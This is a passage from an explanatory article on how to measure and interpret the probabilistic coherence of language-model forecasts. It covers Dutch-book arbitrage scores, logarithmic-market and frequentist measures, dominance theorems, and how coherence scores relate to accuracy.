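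Andrews points out that, because of the equivalence, if a set of answers passes, no further test of the same answers can show them to be incoherent, though new questions can still reveal incoherence.

### The largest guaranteed profit

Andrews and Sarkar turn the theorem into a score by computing the best Dutch book. They first list the atoms, which are the finest outcomes that the events can distinguish. Let M_ij be 1 if event i happens in atom j and 0 if it doesn't, let p_i be the model's estimate for event i, and let b_i be the number of $1 tickets that an arbitrageur buys on it (negative if the arbitrageur sells). The arbitrage profit is

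max over b, min over j, of Σ_i b_i (M_ij − p_i), subject to Σ_i |b_i| ≤ 1.

The sum is the arbitrageur's profit in atom j. The minimum is the profit in the worst atom, and taking the maximum over bets makes that profit as large as possible. Without the limit on total stakes, the arbitrageur could double the profit by doubling every bet. In the example with 0.6 for both rain and no rain, the best bets sell half a ticket on each. They bring in $0.60 and cost $0.50, so the score is 0.10.

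This is a linear program, a type of problem that standard software solves quickly. But the work grows with the number of atoms, which rises fast. Four ranges over four days already give 4⁴ = 256 atoms.

In one particularly incoherent case from their data, a model gave a probability of 0.4000 to a return between −1 and 0, 0.3833 to a return between 0 and 1, and 0.8167 to a return between −1 and 1. The first two estimates should add up to the third, but their sum is 0.7833. The arbitrageur buys a third of a ticket on each narrow range for a total of $0.2611 and sells a third of a ticket on the wide range for $0.2722. If the return falls in either narrow range, the arbitrageur receives a third of a dollar and owes the same amount. If it falls outside both, no ticket pays. Either way, the arbitrageur keeps 0.0111 per unit staked, which is the gap of 0.0334 divided by the number of bets, three.

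The same number is also the smallest distance d for which some coherent set of estimates lies within d of the model's answer on every event. In the example, raising the two narrow estimates by 0.0111 and lowering the wide one by 0.0111 gives 0.4111, 0.3944 and 0.8056. The first two now sum to the third, apart from rounding. Smaller changes would not close the gap.

Profit and distance coincide because of the minimax theorem, a standard result in game theory. Suppose an opponent chooses a probability distribution over the atoms to keep the arbitrageur's average profit low. The theorem implies that, if both play their best, this profit is the same whichever of them moves first. If the opponent moves first, the arbitrageur does best to put the whole stake on the event where the model's estimate is furthest from the probability the opponent's distribution gives it. The opponent therefore chooses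 the distribution that makes this largest gap as small as possible, and that gap is the distance.

The distance also shows how much incoherence rounding can cause. Andrews and Sarkar asked for four decimal places, so rounding moves each estimate by at most 0.00005 and can't produce a profit above that amount. For a model that answers in whole percentages, the limit would be 0.005.

The distance depends only on the largest gap, so it does not measure how many faults there are. A model with one bad pair of estimates among 50 unrelated pairs gets the same score as a model with 50 equally bad pairs. To find out how common faults are, the evaluator has to score small groups of estimates separately and average the scores, as Andrews and Sarkar do across 100 combinations of stock and date.

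### A market with moving prices

Paleka and colleagues instead limit the arbitrageur's profit by treating the model's estimates as the opening prices of a market maker who adjusts each price in response to trades. An arbitrageur who moves a price from p to p′ earns log p′ − log p if the event happens, and log(1 − p′) − log(1 − p) if it doesn't. The score is the largest total profit the arbitrageur can guarantee.

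If rain and no rain both start at 0.6, the trader moves both prices to 0.5. If it rains, the trade on rain loses log(0.6/0.5) = 0.182 and the trade on no rain earns log(0.5/0.4) = 0.223, for a profit of 0.041. If it stays dry, the two amounts swap and the profit is the same. For a negation pair with estimates a for P and b for not-P, the general formula is

V = −2 log(√(a(1 − b)) + √((1 − a)b)).

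An estimate of b for not-P implies 1 − b for P, so the formula in effect compares a with 1 − b. When they are equal, the square roots are a and 1 − a, which sum to 1, so the score is 0.

The estimates 0.5 and 0.6 give −2 log(0.4472 + 0.5477) ≈ 0.010. The estimates 0.89 and 0.01 give −2 log(0.9387 + 0.0332) ≈ 0.057, more than five times as much, although each pair's sum differs from 1 by 0.1. The second result is larger because the measure responds to ratios. An estimate of 0.89 for rain means odds of about 8 to 1, whereas 0.01 for no rain means odds of 99 to 1 for rain. The first pair is much closer, since 0.5 for rain means even odds and 0.6 for no rain means odds of 2 to 3 for rain.

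Paleka and colleagues consider this an advantage over earlier measures, which mostly scored the two pairs the same. It is an advantage when the estimates concern rare disasters, where the difference between 1% and 11% can decide whether anyone prepares. But someone deciding only whether to take an umbrella would do the same at 89% as at 99%, and could reasonably prefer a measure that treats the pairs alike.

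The market also allows bets on conditional questions. A bet on wind if it rains is cancelled if it stays dry, so the trader's profit on it is zero. The formula for the conditional check is the negation formula with f(P) × f(Q given P) in place of a and f(P and Q) in place of 1 − b. Most of the other rules have no manageable formula, so a program finds the profit numerically.

### Allowing for chance errors

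Even a good forecaster's estimates may be slightly off by chance. Paleka and colleagues therefore also use a frequentist measure, which asks whether a violation is too large to be an accident. They imagine a forecaster who simulates the world n times and reports how often each event occurs. If the true probability is p, the standard deviation of such an estimate is √(p(1 − p)/n), which is largest at 0.5 and shrinks towards 0 and 1. For a negation pair, the score is

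v = |a + b − 1| / √(a(1 − a) + b(1 − b) + 0.001),

where the 0.001 prevents division by zero. A pair fails if v exceeds 0.129. This is 2.58 standard deviations for a forecaster with 400 simulations, so a forecaster of that kind would fail only about 1% of the time.

The table applies the three measures to four negation pairs.

| Rain | No rain | Sum | Linear program | Logarithmic market | Frequentist |
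|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 0.60 | 1.20 | 0.100 | 0.041 | 0.288 |
| 0.50 | 0.60 | 1.10 | 0.050 | 0.010 | 0.143 |
| 0.89 | 0.01 | 0.90 | 0.050 | 0.057 | 0.303 |
| 1.00 | 0.01 | 1.01 | 0.005 | 0.010 | 0.096 |

The linear program depends only on how far the sum is from 1, while the other two measures are stricter when the probabilities are near 0 or 1. The measures don't always agree on what counts as a failure. The pair in the last row just reaches the logarithmic measure's threshold of 0.01 but passes the frequentist test.

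In the first two rows, doubling the gap from 0.1 to 0.2 doubles the linear and frequentist scores but quadruples the logarithmic one. For small gaps in negation pairs, the logarithmic score is roughly half the square of the frequentist score. An average of logarithmic scores therefore depends more on a few large violations.

Paleka and colleagues chose the number 400 so that the two thresholds roughly match. They did not measure how noisy any particular model is, so a model with very unstable answers can fail this test through noise alone, and the test allows for noise even when a model always gives the same answer.

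### Which distance to the nearest coherent estimates?

The measure based on the logarithmic market can also be read as a distance. Hess and Levine define incoherence as the distance from the stated estimates to the nearest coherent set, and leave the choice of distance open. One of their options adds up the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the coherent and the stated estimate for each event. For a negation pair, this simplifies to the formula of Paleka and colleagues. Another option, which adds up twice the squared difference for each event, gives a negation pair a score of (a + b − 1)².

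The choice also affects which coherent set of estimates is nearest. Suppose exactly one of three things will happen and their estimated probabilities are 0.1, 0.6 and 0.99. The first two corrections below are from Hess and Levine, and the third is implied by the distance in the linear program.

| Distance | First event | Second event | Third event |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated estimates | 0.10 | 0.60 | 0.99 |
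| Kullback–Leibler divergence | 0.01 | 0.11 | 0.89 |
| Kullback–Leibler divergence, reversed | 0.04 | 0.30 | 0.66 |
| Largest single change | 0.00 | 0.305 | 0.695 |

The ordinary divergence largely preserves the estimate of 0.99, because moving it far from near-certainty would greatly increase the divergence. Reversing the divergence, by swapping the stated and coherent estimates in the formula, gives extreme estimates less weight.

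Hess and Levine recommend the ordinary version for a forecaster who wants to repair their conflicting beliefs and expects to be scored logarithmically, since each proper scoring rule has a matching distance. They recommend the reversed version for combining independent sources that have each counted how often an event occurred, because in that case it finds the most likely true probabilities. A single language model's answers are closer to the first case. An evaluator who only wants to detect incoherence can use any of these distances, since all are zero exactly when the estimates are coherent.

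### Reasoning through a hidden fact

Some questions depend on a fact that the model has to infer. In *Latent Coherence*, Potash (2026) tested whether models' estimates stay coherent on such questions. In one type of question, the model reads news reports on whether a textile plant will close, along with records of how accurate each source has been. The prompt doesn't reveal whether each source is careful or careless.

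In separate calls, the model estimates the probability that the plant will close (X), that the source is careful (Z), and that it is careless (not-Z). It also estimates the probability of closure under each assumption about the source. Suppose it gives P(Z) = 0.7, P(not-Z) = 0.3, P(X given Z) = 0.8 and P(X given not-Z) = 0.3. By the law of total probability, the same principle as the expected-evidence rule, these imply

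P(X) = 0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.65.

If the model's direct answer is 0.75, the two routes disagree. Potash measures the disagreement in log-odds, where the log-odds of p are log(p/(1 − p)). The residual is

log(0.75/0.25) − log(0.65/0.35) = 1.10 − 0.62 = 0.48.

A positive residual means the direct answer is higher than the one the model's other estimates imply. Log-odds give extra weight to small changes near 0 and 1, so raising an estimate from 1% to 2% counts about as much as raising it from 33% to 50%. Near 50%, a residual of 0.1 corresponds to a gap of roughly 2.5 percentage points.

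Log-odds are infinite at 0 and 1, so Potash raises estimates below 0.01 to 0.01 and lowers those above 0.99 to 0.99. The choice of limits can affect the results for models that often give probabilities of 0 or 1. Widening the limits to 0.001 and 0.999 raised Gemini 3.8 Flash's average residual from 0.26 to 0.37 but barely changed the other six models' averages.

A second inconsistency can also make the residual smaller. If the model gave 0.4 instead of 0.3 to "careless", its estimates for the source would add up to 1.1. The implied probability of closure would rise to 0.68 and the residual would fall to 0.34, even though the answers would be less coherent. Potash checked for this by rescaling the estimates for the hidden fact to add up to 1. The average residuals fell by no more than 0.07, and only two models with almost equal scores swapped places.

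### Separating rewording noise from persistent incoherence

A residual of 0.48 could result from the particular wording of the questions. To check this, Potash asked some of them in three wordings, beginning "What is the probability that", "How likely is it that" and "Estimate the probability that". In an invented example, two models both have a residual of 0.48 with the first wording.

| | Wording 1 | Wording 2 | Wording 3 | Average | Rewording noise | Persistent residual |
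|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 0.48 | 0.38 | 0.58 | 0.48 | 0.10 | 0.48 |
| Model B | 0.48 | −0.48 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.48 | 0.00 |

In every wording, Model A's direct answer is higher than its other estimates imply. Model B's residuals cancel out across wordings, so averaging over wordings would make its estimates consistent with one another.

The calculation assumes that each residual is the sum of a true residual, which belongs to the question, and an error that changes with the wording. The variance of a question's three residuals, averaged over all questions, estimates σ², the variance of the error. The persistent residual is

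√(average of r̄² − σ²/3),

where r̄ is a question's average residual over the three wordings. If the difference under the root is negative, the persistent residual counts as zero.

The σ²/3 term corrects for the noise that remains after averaging three noisy numbers. If the true residuals were all zero and σ were 0.5, the averages would typically be about 0.5/√3 ≈ 0.29 away from zero. Without the correction, a coherent but unstable model would appear to have a persistent residual of about 0.29.

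The persistent residual can have two sources. A model's direct answers may all err in the same direction, in which case a fixed correction would help, or they may be too high on some questions and too low on others. Potash distinguishes these cases by comparing the average of the true residuals with their spread.

These estimates need many questions. Potash had only 83 sets of three residuals per model, so its confidence intervals are wide. Replacing negative values with zero biases the estimate upwards when the true value is close to zero, so only an interval that excludes zero is good evidence of persistent incoherence. The three wordings differ only slightly, and a fault that appears in all three might disappear if the prompt were completely rewritten. Each wording was tried only once, so the "rewording noise" includes any randomness in the model's answers to identical prompts.

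Evaluators who use the linear program can also average estimates across wordings. If one wording gives 0.6 for rain and 0.5 for no rain, and another gives 0.4 and 0.5, each pair has an arbitrage profit of 0.05, but the averages are 0.5 and 0.5, with a profit of zero. Averaging the estimates first never gives a higher profit than averaging the separate profits. Repeating the same prompt is no substitute for rewording it. When Andrews and Sarkar asked GPT-OSS-120B each question five times in identical words, 95% of its answers were the same all five times, so there was little to average out.

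Andrews, by contrast, would count disagreement between paraphrases as a violation like any other. This suits an evaluator who cares about users, because a user who asks once gets the unstable answer whatever its cause. Potash's separation is more useful to a developer deciding what to fix.

### How the choice of questions affects the score

Every measure depends on which questions the evaluator asks. With the linear program, adding events cannot lower the score, because the arbitrageur can still make all the old bets. The scores of a model tested on 14 events and another tested on 50 are therefore not comparable.

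The profit from a given gap also depends on the number of estimates in the rule. In the stock example, a gap of 0.0334 gave a profit of 0.0111 because the rule involved three estimates, while the same gap in a negation pair would give 0.0167. The program covers only plain events, so an evaluator who wants to test conditional estimates needs the market measure or Potash's residual.

Two tests with the same number of questions can differ in how demanding they are. Andrews and Sarkar compared sets of eight questions about two stocks. Four questions were about the first stock alone, one for each range its return could fall in, and four were about both stocks together. In the linked sets, the four joint events paired one range for the first stock with each of the second stock's ranges, so their probabilities had to add up to the estimate for that first range. In the dispersed sets, the joint events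 were spread over different ranges, so this constraint didn't apply. GPT-OSS-120B's arbitrage profit was higher on the linked sets by an average of 0.00097 per unit staked, nearly half of its average of 0.0021 in the basic test with one stock.

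## What does coherence prove about accuracy?

If a forecaster gives 0.6 to rain and 0.6 to no rain, the incoherence alone proves that other estimates would have scored better whether or not it rains. But coherent estimates can be far from the truth, and an incoherent forecaster can score much better than a coherent one.

### The dominance theorem

Suppose the forecaster's penalty is the sum of the squared errors on the two statements. If it rains, the errors are 0.4 and 0.6, and the penalty is 0.16 + 0.36 = 0.52. If it stays dry, the errors swap and the penalty is the same. Estimates of 0.5 and 0.5 would give a penalty of 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.50 in either case. One set of estimates dominates another if its penalty is lower in every possible outcome, so 0.5 and 0.5 dominate 0.6 and 0.6.

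The result for squared error goes back to de Finetti. According to *Dominating countably many forecasts* (2014), he defined coherent forecasts both as those that allow no Dutch book and as those that no rival forecasts dominate under the Brier score. The same forecasts are coherent under both definitions.

Predd, Osherson and colleagues (2007), in *Probabilistic coherence and proper scoring rules*, proved a more general version. It covers any finite list of events and any strictly proper scoring rule that is continuous, meaning that the score never jumps when an estimate changes slightly. The theorem has two parts:

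- For every incoherent set of estimates, some coherent set has a lower total penalty in every possible outcome.
- For a coherent set of estimates, no other set does at least as well in every possible outcome.

The second part follows from the definition of a strictly proper rule, under which coherent forecasters expect their own honest estimates to score better than any others. If a rival set did at least as well in every outcome, a coherent forecaster would expect it to do at least as well on average, which contradicts the definition.

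### The geometry for the Brier score

When the penalty is squared error, a graph can illustrate the first part. The horizontal axis shows the estimate for rain, and the vertical axis shows the estimate for no rain. The two possible outcomes are the points (1, 0) and (0, 1), and the coherent estimates form the straight line between them. The penalty is the squared distance from the forecaster's point to the outcome that occurs.

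The point on the line nearest to (0.6, 0.6) is (0.5, 0.5), and the shortest path to it meets the line at a right angle. The forecaster's point, the corrected point and either outcome therefore form a right-angled triangle. By Pythagoras's theorem,

0.52 = 0.02 + 0.50,

where 0.02 is the squared distance between the stated and corrected estimates. The correction saves that amount whether or not it rains. If the estimates for a statement and its negation add up to 1 + g, the correction takes g/2 off each and saves g²/2.

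With more events, the coherent estimates fill a shape with flat faces, and the nearest point may lie on an edge or a corner. The angle there is at least a right angle, so moving to that point lowers the penalty by at least the squared distance. Predd and colleagues give an example with two events, one of which implies the other. Suppose a forecaster gives 0.95 to "heavy rain" and only 0.55 to "rain". The table compares the penalty for these estimates with the penalties for two coherent alternatives, including (0.60, 0.90) from their example.

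| Outcome | Stated (0.95, 0.55) | Nearest coherent (0.75, 0.75) | Another coherent set (0.60, 0.90) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heavy rain | 0.205 | 0.125 | 0.170 |
| Light rain | 1.105 | 0.625 | 0.370 |
| No rain | 1.205 | 1.125 | 1.170 |

Both alternatives dominate the stated estimates. The nearest coherent set reduces the error by at least 0.08, the largest reduction any correction can guarantee. The other set guarantees a reduction of only 0.035, but reduces the error much more if the rain is light.

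For other scoring rules, the proof replaces squared distance with the distance that matches the rule. Under the log score, estimates of 0.6 and 0.6 have a total penalty of 1.427 in either outcome, and estimates of 0.5 and 0.5 have a total penalty of 1.386. In Paleka and colleagues' logarithmic market, a trader could guarantee a profit of 0.041, the difference between these penalties, from the 0.6 estimates, because moving a price earns exactly as much as the move improves the log score. Their measure of incoherence is therefore the largest improvement in the log score that a correction can guarantee.

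### Which scores the theorem covers

Whether an incoherent forecaster has a guaranteed way to improve depends on how the evaluator measures accuracy. Suppose the forecaster estimates the probabilities of a statement and its negation, and the penalty is the total absolute error. Estimates of 0.6 and 0.6 then receive a penalty of 0.4 + 0.6 = 1 whether the statement is true or false, and so do estimates of 0.5 and 0.5. For any pair of estimates, the penalties in the two possible outcomes add up to 2, so no pair can have a lower penalty than another in both outcomes. An incoherent forecaster therefore has no guaranteed way to improve under this measure.

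The earlier example of the forecaster who gained by reporting certainty showed that absolute error is not a proper scoring rule. It is also not enough for a rule to be proper without being strictly proper. A rule that gives every forecast zero penalty is proper, but no forecast can beat another under it.

The continuity of the scoring rule also matters. Pruss (2021), in *Necessary and Sufficient Conditions for Domination Results for Proper Scoring Rules*, constructs a strictly proper rule for two outcomes that switches formula when the probability of one of them passes 0.5. The jump leaves a gap in the scores that coherent forecasts can receive, and an incoherent forecast can be assigned a score in that gap that no coherent forecast beats in both outcomes. Pruss also found the weakest condition on a strictly proper rule that rules out such cases. The Brier and log scores are continuous, so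 the problem does not arise with them.

Predd and colleagues assumed that the total penalty is a sum of separate penalties for each event. Richard Pettigrew later announced a proof that didn't need this assumption. His proof had flaws, but Michael Nielsen and Pruss found correct proofs.

### Comparing different forecasters

The theorem compares a forecaster with a corrected version of the same forecaster, so it does not imply that coherent forecasters are more accurate than incoherent ones. Suppose Dan gives 0.9 to rain and 0.2 to no rain, and Eva gives 0.3 and 0.7. Dan's estimates are incoherent because they add up to 1.1, while Eva's are coherent. If it rains, Dan's estimates are still closer to the truth than Eva's.

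| Estimates for rain and no rain | Penalty if it rains | Penalty if it stays dry |
|---|---|---|
| Dan (0.90, 0.20) | 0.050 | 1.450 |
| Dan, corrected (0.85, 0.15) | 0.045 | 1.445 |
| Eva (0.30, 0.70) | 0.980 | 0.180 |

If it rains, Dan's penalty is about a twentieth of Eva's. Dan does better than Eva on average whenever the true chance of rain is above about 58%. Correcting his estimates lowers his penalty by only 0.005.

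The reduction in penalty is small because it depends on the square of the gap. Paleka and colleagues start counting a negation check as failed at a gap of about 0.1. A coherent forecaster whose two estimates are each 0.1 away from the true probabilities receives an average extra penalty of 0.02, four times the penalty that Dan's incoherence adds.

Once Dan has corrected his estimates, the theorem can't help anyone choose between him and Eva, because neither of two different coherent sets of estimates dominates the other (the theorem's second part). To compare their accuracy, an evaluator has to find out whether it rains, preferably on many days.

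### A guaranteed improvement may not be the best one

The correction that is certain to help is sometimes a poor choice. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Utility Arguments for Epistemic Norms* (2011) discusses an example from Kenny Easwaran and Branden Fitelson. Someone knows that a trick coin has a 0.7 chance of landing heads, and assigns 0.7 to heads but 0.6 to tails. The obvious repair is to keep the estimate for heads, which matches the evidence, and lower the estimate for tails to 0.3.

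The obvious repair does not dominate the original estimates under the Brier score. If the coin lands tails, its penalty is 0.98, while the original's is 0.65. The coherent estimates that dominate the original all give heads a probability between about 0.53 and 0.57. When the chance of heads is 0.7, the nearest coherent pair, 0.55 and 0.45, has an average penalty of 0.465, compared with 0.42 for the obvious repair and 0.51 for the original. Requiring an improvement in every outcome therefore moves the correct estimate for heads away from the truth and makes the estimates less accurate on average than the obvious repair.

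A correction that is certain to improve a forecaster's score under one scoring rule can worsen it under another. A forecaster who estimates 0.89 for rain and 0.01 for no rain gets the largest guaranteed improvement in the log score by changing the estimates to about 0.966 and 0.034. But if it stays dry, that change raises the Brier penalty from 1.77 to 1.87. Changing the estimates to 0.94 and 0.06 instead improves both scores whether or not it rains.

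An evaluator can therefore guarantee a small gain without outside information, but needs evidence about the event itself to find the best repair.

### What a disagreement proves about error

Incoherence does set a minimum on how wrong a model must be. Suppose a model's direct estimate of a probability is a, and its other answers imply that the same probability is b. If the true probability is t, then

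|a − b| ≤ |a − t| + |b − t|.

If a and b are two estimates of the same true probability t, then by the triangle inequality their errors add up to at least the distance between a and b. For example, a model that gives 0.6 to both rain and no rain has a direct estimate of 0.6 for rain and an implied estimate of 0.4. The two errors must add up to at least 0.2, so at least one estimate is off by 0.1 or more. An evaluator can work this out without knowing t.

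Potash uses the same inequality in log-odds. In the earlier textile plant example, the model's direct estimate of closure was 0.75, its other answers implied 0.65, and the residual was 0.48. If the true probability is 0.70, the errors are about 0.25 and 0.23, which add up to the residual. If it is 0.20, the errors are about 2.5 and 2.0, which add up to about nine times the residual. The residual therefore gives a minimum for the combined error but no maximum. If both estimates are 0.75, the minimum is zero and the evaluator has learned nothing about accuracy.

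The inequality also doesn't show which route is further from the truth. Potash could check this because his questions have exact answers. On questions where the residual exceeded 0.5, Gemini 3.8 Flash's direct answers had an average error of 1.68 log-odds, compared with 1.25 for the probabilities implied by its other answers. For Claude Haiku 5.5, the direct answers were better, with an average error of 0.89 against 1.41. GLM 5.3's two routes were about equally wrong. These averages come from only 25 to 32 cases per model, but they don't support a general rule of trusting either the direct answer or the implied one.

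Incoherence also implies a minimum error for larger sets of estimates. The true probabilities are coherent, so a model's estimates can't be closer to them than to the nearest coherent set. The arbitrage profit in Andrews and Sarkar's linear program measures the distance to that set. In their stock example the profit is 0.0111, so at least one estimate must differ from the true probability by 0.0111 or more.

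### Coherent and wrong

A forecaster who is certain of a wrong outcome is coherent but can get a terrible score. The table shows how much coherence and accuracy can differ for three invented forecasters, scored on Andrews and Sarkar's fourteen events, which are all built from four ranges for a stock's return. The arbitrage profit is per unit staked, and lower is better in both columns.

| Forecaster | Arbitrage profit | Brier score |
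|---|---|---|
| Certain that the return will fall in the lowest range, and wrong | 0 | 0.571 |
| Gives each of the four ranges a probability of 0.25 | 0 | 0.214 |
| Gives 0.5 to every event | 0.25 | 0.250 |

The certain forecaster is wrong on eight of the fourteen events, with a squared error of 1 on each. The forecaster who always says 0.5 is incoherent, giving the four ranges a total probability of 2 instead of 1, but receives less than half the certain forecaster's penalty. The forecaster who treats the ranges as equally likely is as coherent as the certain one and has the lowest penalty of the three.

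Andrews makes the same point about coherence tests in general. If a model passes, its answers fit some set of prior beliefs, but he warns that those beliefs "could be terrible". He recommends using coherence tests alongside other forms of evaluation.

Always answering 0.5 shows how an uninformative model can do well on individual consistency checks. Of Paleka and colleagues' ten checks, it passes seven:

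- The negation check holds because 0.5 + 0.5 = 1.
- The paraphrase and consequence checks hold because all estimates are equal.
- The "and", "or" and "and-or" checks hold because 0.5 lies within the required limits and 0.5 + 0.5 = 0.5 + 0.5.
- The expected-evidence check holds because 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.5.

A model that answers 0.5 to every question fails the conditional check, because its estimates for "P" and "Q given P" multiply to 0.25, while its estimate for "P and Q" is 0.5. It fails the chained version for the same reason. It also fails the "but" check, because its estimates for "rain" and "wind without rain" add up to 1, while its estimate for "rain or wind" is 0.5.

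These failures have the same explanation. If rain, wind, and both together each have a probability of 0.5, no probability is left for wind without rain, so the forecaster should give 0 to "wind without rain" and 1 to "wind, if it rains". An evaluator who tests only negations, paraphrases and implications will miss this fault and give a perfect mark to a model whose estimates carry no information.

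### Calibrated and incoherent

Always answering 0.5 can also produce perfect calibration. Suppose an evaluator asks a model about many three-candidate contests, each with exactly one winner. For each contest, the model gives the probability of six statements, which say that each candidate will win and that each will not. One of the three "will win" statements is true and two of the three "will not win" statements are true, so half of the six are true. A model that answers 0.5 every time therefore has a calibration error of 0.

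Yet the model's estimates for the three candidates add up to 1.5 instead of 1. The negation check doesn't detect this, because each candidate's chances of winning and of not winning add up to 1.

Giving each candidate 1/3 to win and 2/3 to lose would fix the incoherence and keep the calibration perfect, since a third of the statements with an estimate of 1/3 are true and two thirds of those with an estimate of 2/3 are. The total squared error would fall from 1.5 to 1.33 in every contest, so one perfectly calibrated model can dominate another.

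The example works because calibration pools all statements that receive the same estimate. Statements that a candidate will win are true less often than estimated, and statements that a candidate will lose are true more often, but these errors cancel in the pool. If the evaluator had used only the statements about winning, one third would have been true and the calibration error would have been 0.17.

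Coherence and calibration are connected, because a coherent forecaster who gives 0.7 to each of many statements must expect 70% of them to be true. Bas van Fraassen and Abner Shimony each argued that forecasters who aim for calibration must be coherent. Joyce (1998), in *A Nonpragmatic Vindication of Probabilism*, objected that calibration is a poor measure of accuracy.

Joyce considers four statements, of which the first two are true. Estimates of 0.5 for all four are perfectly calibrated. Estimates of 1, 1, 0.1 and 0 are slightly miscalibrated, although each is closer to the truth. He then imagines someone who has strong evidence for the first two statements and gives them 0.9, and gives the other two 0.5. This person learns that exactly two of the four are true. The sensible response is to lower the estimates for the last two. Lowering the first two to 0.5 instead would guarantee perfect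 calibration, but it would ignore the evidence.

### Is accuracy the reason to be coherent?

The threat of a Dutch book gives people a practical reason to obey the laws of probability. The philosopher Joyce thought this was the wrong kind of reason, citing Ralph Kennedy and Charles Chihara's argument that a sure loss of money is irrelevant to whether a person's beliefs are true. Pruss raises another difficulty. Some ways of basing decisions on inconsistent beliefs avoid every Dutch book, so a person can escape the threat of losing money without making their beliefs consistent.

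Joyce argued instead that incoherent beliefs are less accurate than they need to be. He proposed six conditions that any reasonable measure of inaccuracy should meet. One is that moving a single estimate closer to the truth always improves accuracy. He then proved that, under any measure meeting these conditions, for every incoherent set of beliefs there is a coherent set that is more accurate whatever the truth turns out to be. If people should try to hold accurate beliefs, they have a reason to be coherent that doesn't depend on betting.

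Maher, in *Joyce's Argument for Probabilism*, replied that two of the argument's six conditions are implausible and that the proof fails without them. The later version of the argument uses Predd and colleagues' theorem and requires only that the measure be continuous and strictly proper. But a sceptic can still ask why accuracy has to be measured that way, since by absolute error, probabilities of 0.5 and 0.5 for a statement and its negation are no more accurate than 0.6 and 0.6.

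Joyce argued in 2009 that for any coherent set of beliefs, some evidence makes exactly those beliefs the right ones to hold. If the accuracy measure were not strictly proper, someone with that evidence could expect other beliefs to be at least as accurate and reasonably switch to them. Alan Hájek has criticized this argument, and Pettigrew has defended it.

One can also accept the scoring rule but object to the step from "dominated" to "irrational". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates this objection with a mind reader who controls whether a statement is true. If you give the statement a probability of 0.8 and its negation 0.1, the mind reader makes the statement true. If you hold any other beliefs, the mind reader makes the statement false when you give it more than 0.5 and true otherwise.

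Estimates of 0.8 for the statement and 0.1 for its negation are incoherent, but their squared error is only 0.05. The nearest coherent estimates, 0.85 and 0.15, would have an error of 0.045 if the statement were still true. But the mind reader makes the statement false if anyone adopts them, which raises their error to 1.445. Every other set of beliefs has an error of at least 0.25. The incoherent beliefs are therefore the most accurate ones a person can actually hold, even though they are dominated.

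Joyce and Pettigrew reply by limiting the argument. They hold that domination is a reason to change one's beliefs only if the change does not affect the facts, and they accept that incoherence is rational in the mind reader's case. Jason Konek and Benjamin Levinstein defend the original argument. They argue that beliefs are supposed to fit the world and actions are supposed to change it, so a principle that fails for actions with side effects can still hold for beliefs. Michael Caie and Selim Berker accept the objection and reject the accuracy argument.

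Joyce and Pettigrew's restriction makes no difference to a weather forecast, because rain does not depend on what anyone predicts. It could matter for a widely published forecast of a bank run, which may frighten customers into withdrawing their money. Correcting an incoherent forecast could then change whether the run happens, so the theorem would not guarantee that the correction improves accuracy.

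## Do coherence scores track accuracy in practice?

The theorems don't settle whether coherent models also tend to be accurate, so researchers have measured both properties on the same questions. Some test whether models with more coherent estimates also get better Brier scores. If they do, coherence could help someone choose a model before any outcomes are known. Others test whether a single model's estimates are further from the truth where they contradict one another. If they are, the contradictions could help someone decide which answers to double-check.

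A coherence score can help identify an inaccurate model without showing which of its answers are worst. For example, a weak model may be slightly incoherent and badly wrong on every question.

### Forecasting news events

Paleka and colleagues tested forecasters based on eight language models from 2024, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1-mini, with and without an instruction to reason in writing first. They used two sets of questions with known outcomes. One had 242 questions that resolved between May and August 2024, taken from the forecasting sites Metaculus and Manifold. The other had 1,000 questions that a language model wrote from news articles, about events in July and August 2024.

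For each of the ten checks, the researchers generated 200 groups of related questions from the first set and 300 from the second. They then correlated each forecaster's average violation with its average Brier score. Lower is better on both, so a positive correlation means the more coherent forecasters tended to be more accurate. The table gives the correlations for their logarithmic-market and frequentist measures of incoherence.

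| Check | News, market | News, frequentist | Forecasting sites, market | Forecasting sites, frequentist |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chained conditional | 0.75 | 0.69 | 0.78 | 0.71 |
| Conditional | 0.71 | 0.69 | 0.92 | 0.87 |
| But | 0.63 | 0.77 | 0.20 | 0.67 |
| And | 0.54 | 0.71 | 0.68 | 0.72 |
| Consequence | 0.21 | 0.30 | 0.51 | 0.52 |
| Paraphrase | 0.13 | 0.24 | 0.57 | 0.61 |
| And-or | 0.02 | 0.06 | 0.20 | 0.25 |
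| Expected evidence | −0.11 | 0.06 | 0.20 | 0.77 |
| Or | −0.24 | −0.31 | 0.14 | 0.24 |
| Negation | −0.36 | −0.13 | 0.60 | 0.67 |
| All checks together | 0.49 | 0.66 | 0.62 | 0.85 |

The conditional check tracked accuracy best on the forecasting-site questions, with a correlation of 0.92, and also tracked it well on the news questions. The negation check tracked accuracy fairly well on the forecasting-site questions, but on the news questions the forecasters that passed it more easily were, if anything, slightly less accurate. Combining all ten checks gave correlations with accuracy between 0.49 and 0.85.

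Some of these differences may arise because forecasters stay close to 0.5. A forecaster who always answers 0.5 fails only the conditional, chained conditional and "but" checks, and those three had the highest correlations on the news questions under the market measure. A forecaster who stays near 0.5 would do well on the negation check but get a mediocre Brier score, which would weaken the correlation for that check. This explanation fits the other question set less well, since the "but" check had a correlation of only 0.20 there under the same measure.

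There were few forecasters, so the correlations are uncertain. With twelve independent forecasters, the 95% intervals would be 0.14 to 0.89 around the correlation of 0.66, −0.77 to 0.27 around −0.36, and 0.73 to 0.98 around 0.92. Chance is therefore an unlikely explanation for the 0.92, even though it is the highest of forty single-check correlations. The true uncertainty is larger, because two versions of the same model are not independent. Paleka and colleagues caution that their selection of forecasters was limited and may not represent future models.

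They also excluded any forecaster with a Brier score worse than 0.25, the score for always answering 0.5. One of these was the basic version of Llama 3.1 8B, the smallest Llama model they tested. Excluding such forecasters was cautious, because one that is bad at everything would have made the correlation look stronger. It also means the results apply only to forecasters with some skill.

More capable models may be better at both forecasting and logic. To see how well general ability predicts forecasting, Paleka and colleagues compared the Brier scores with error rates on the college-level part of MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic knowledge. The correlation was 0.38 on the news questions and 0.55 on the forecasting-site questions. The ten coherence checks combined had higher correlations with the Brier scores on both sets. But with twelve forecasters, the interval around 0.38 would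 run from −0.25 to 0.78, which includes all the combined correlations for news questions.

### Fifteen models on stock returns

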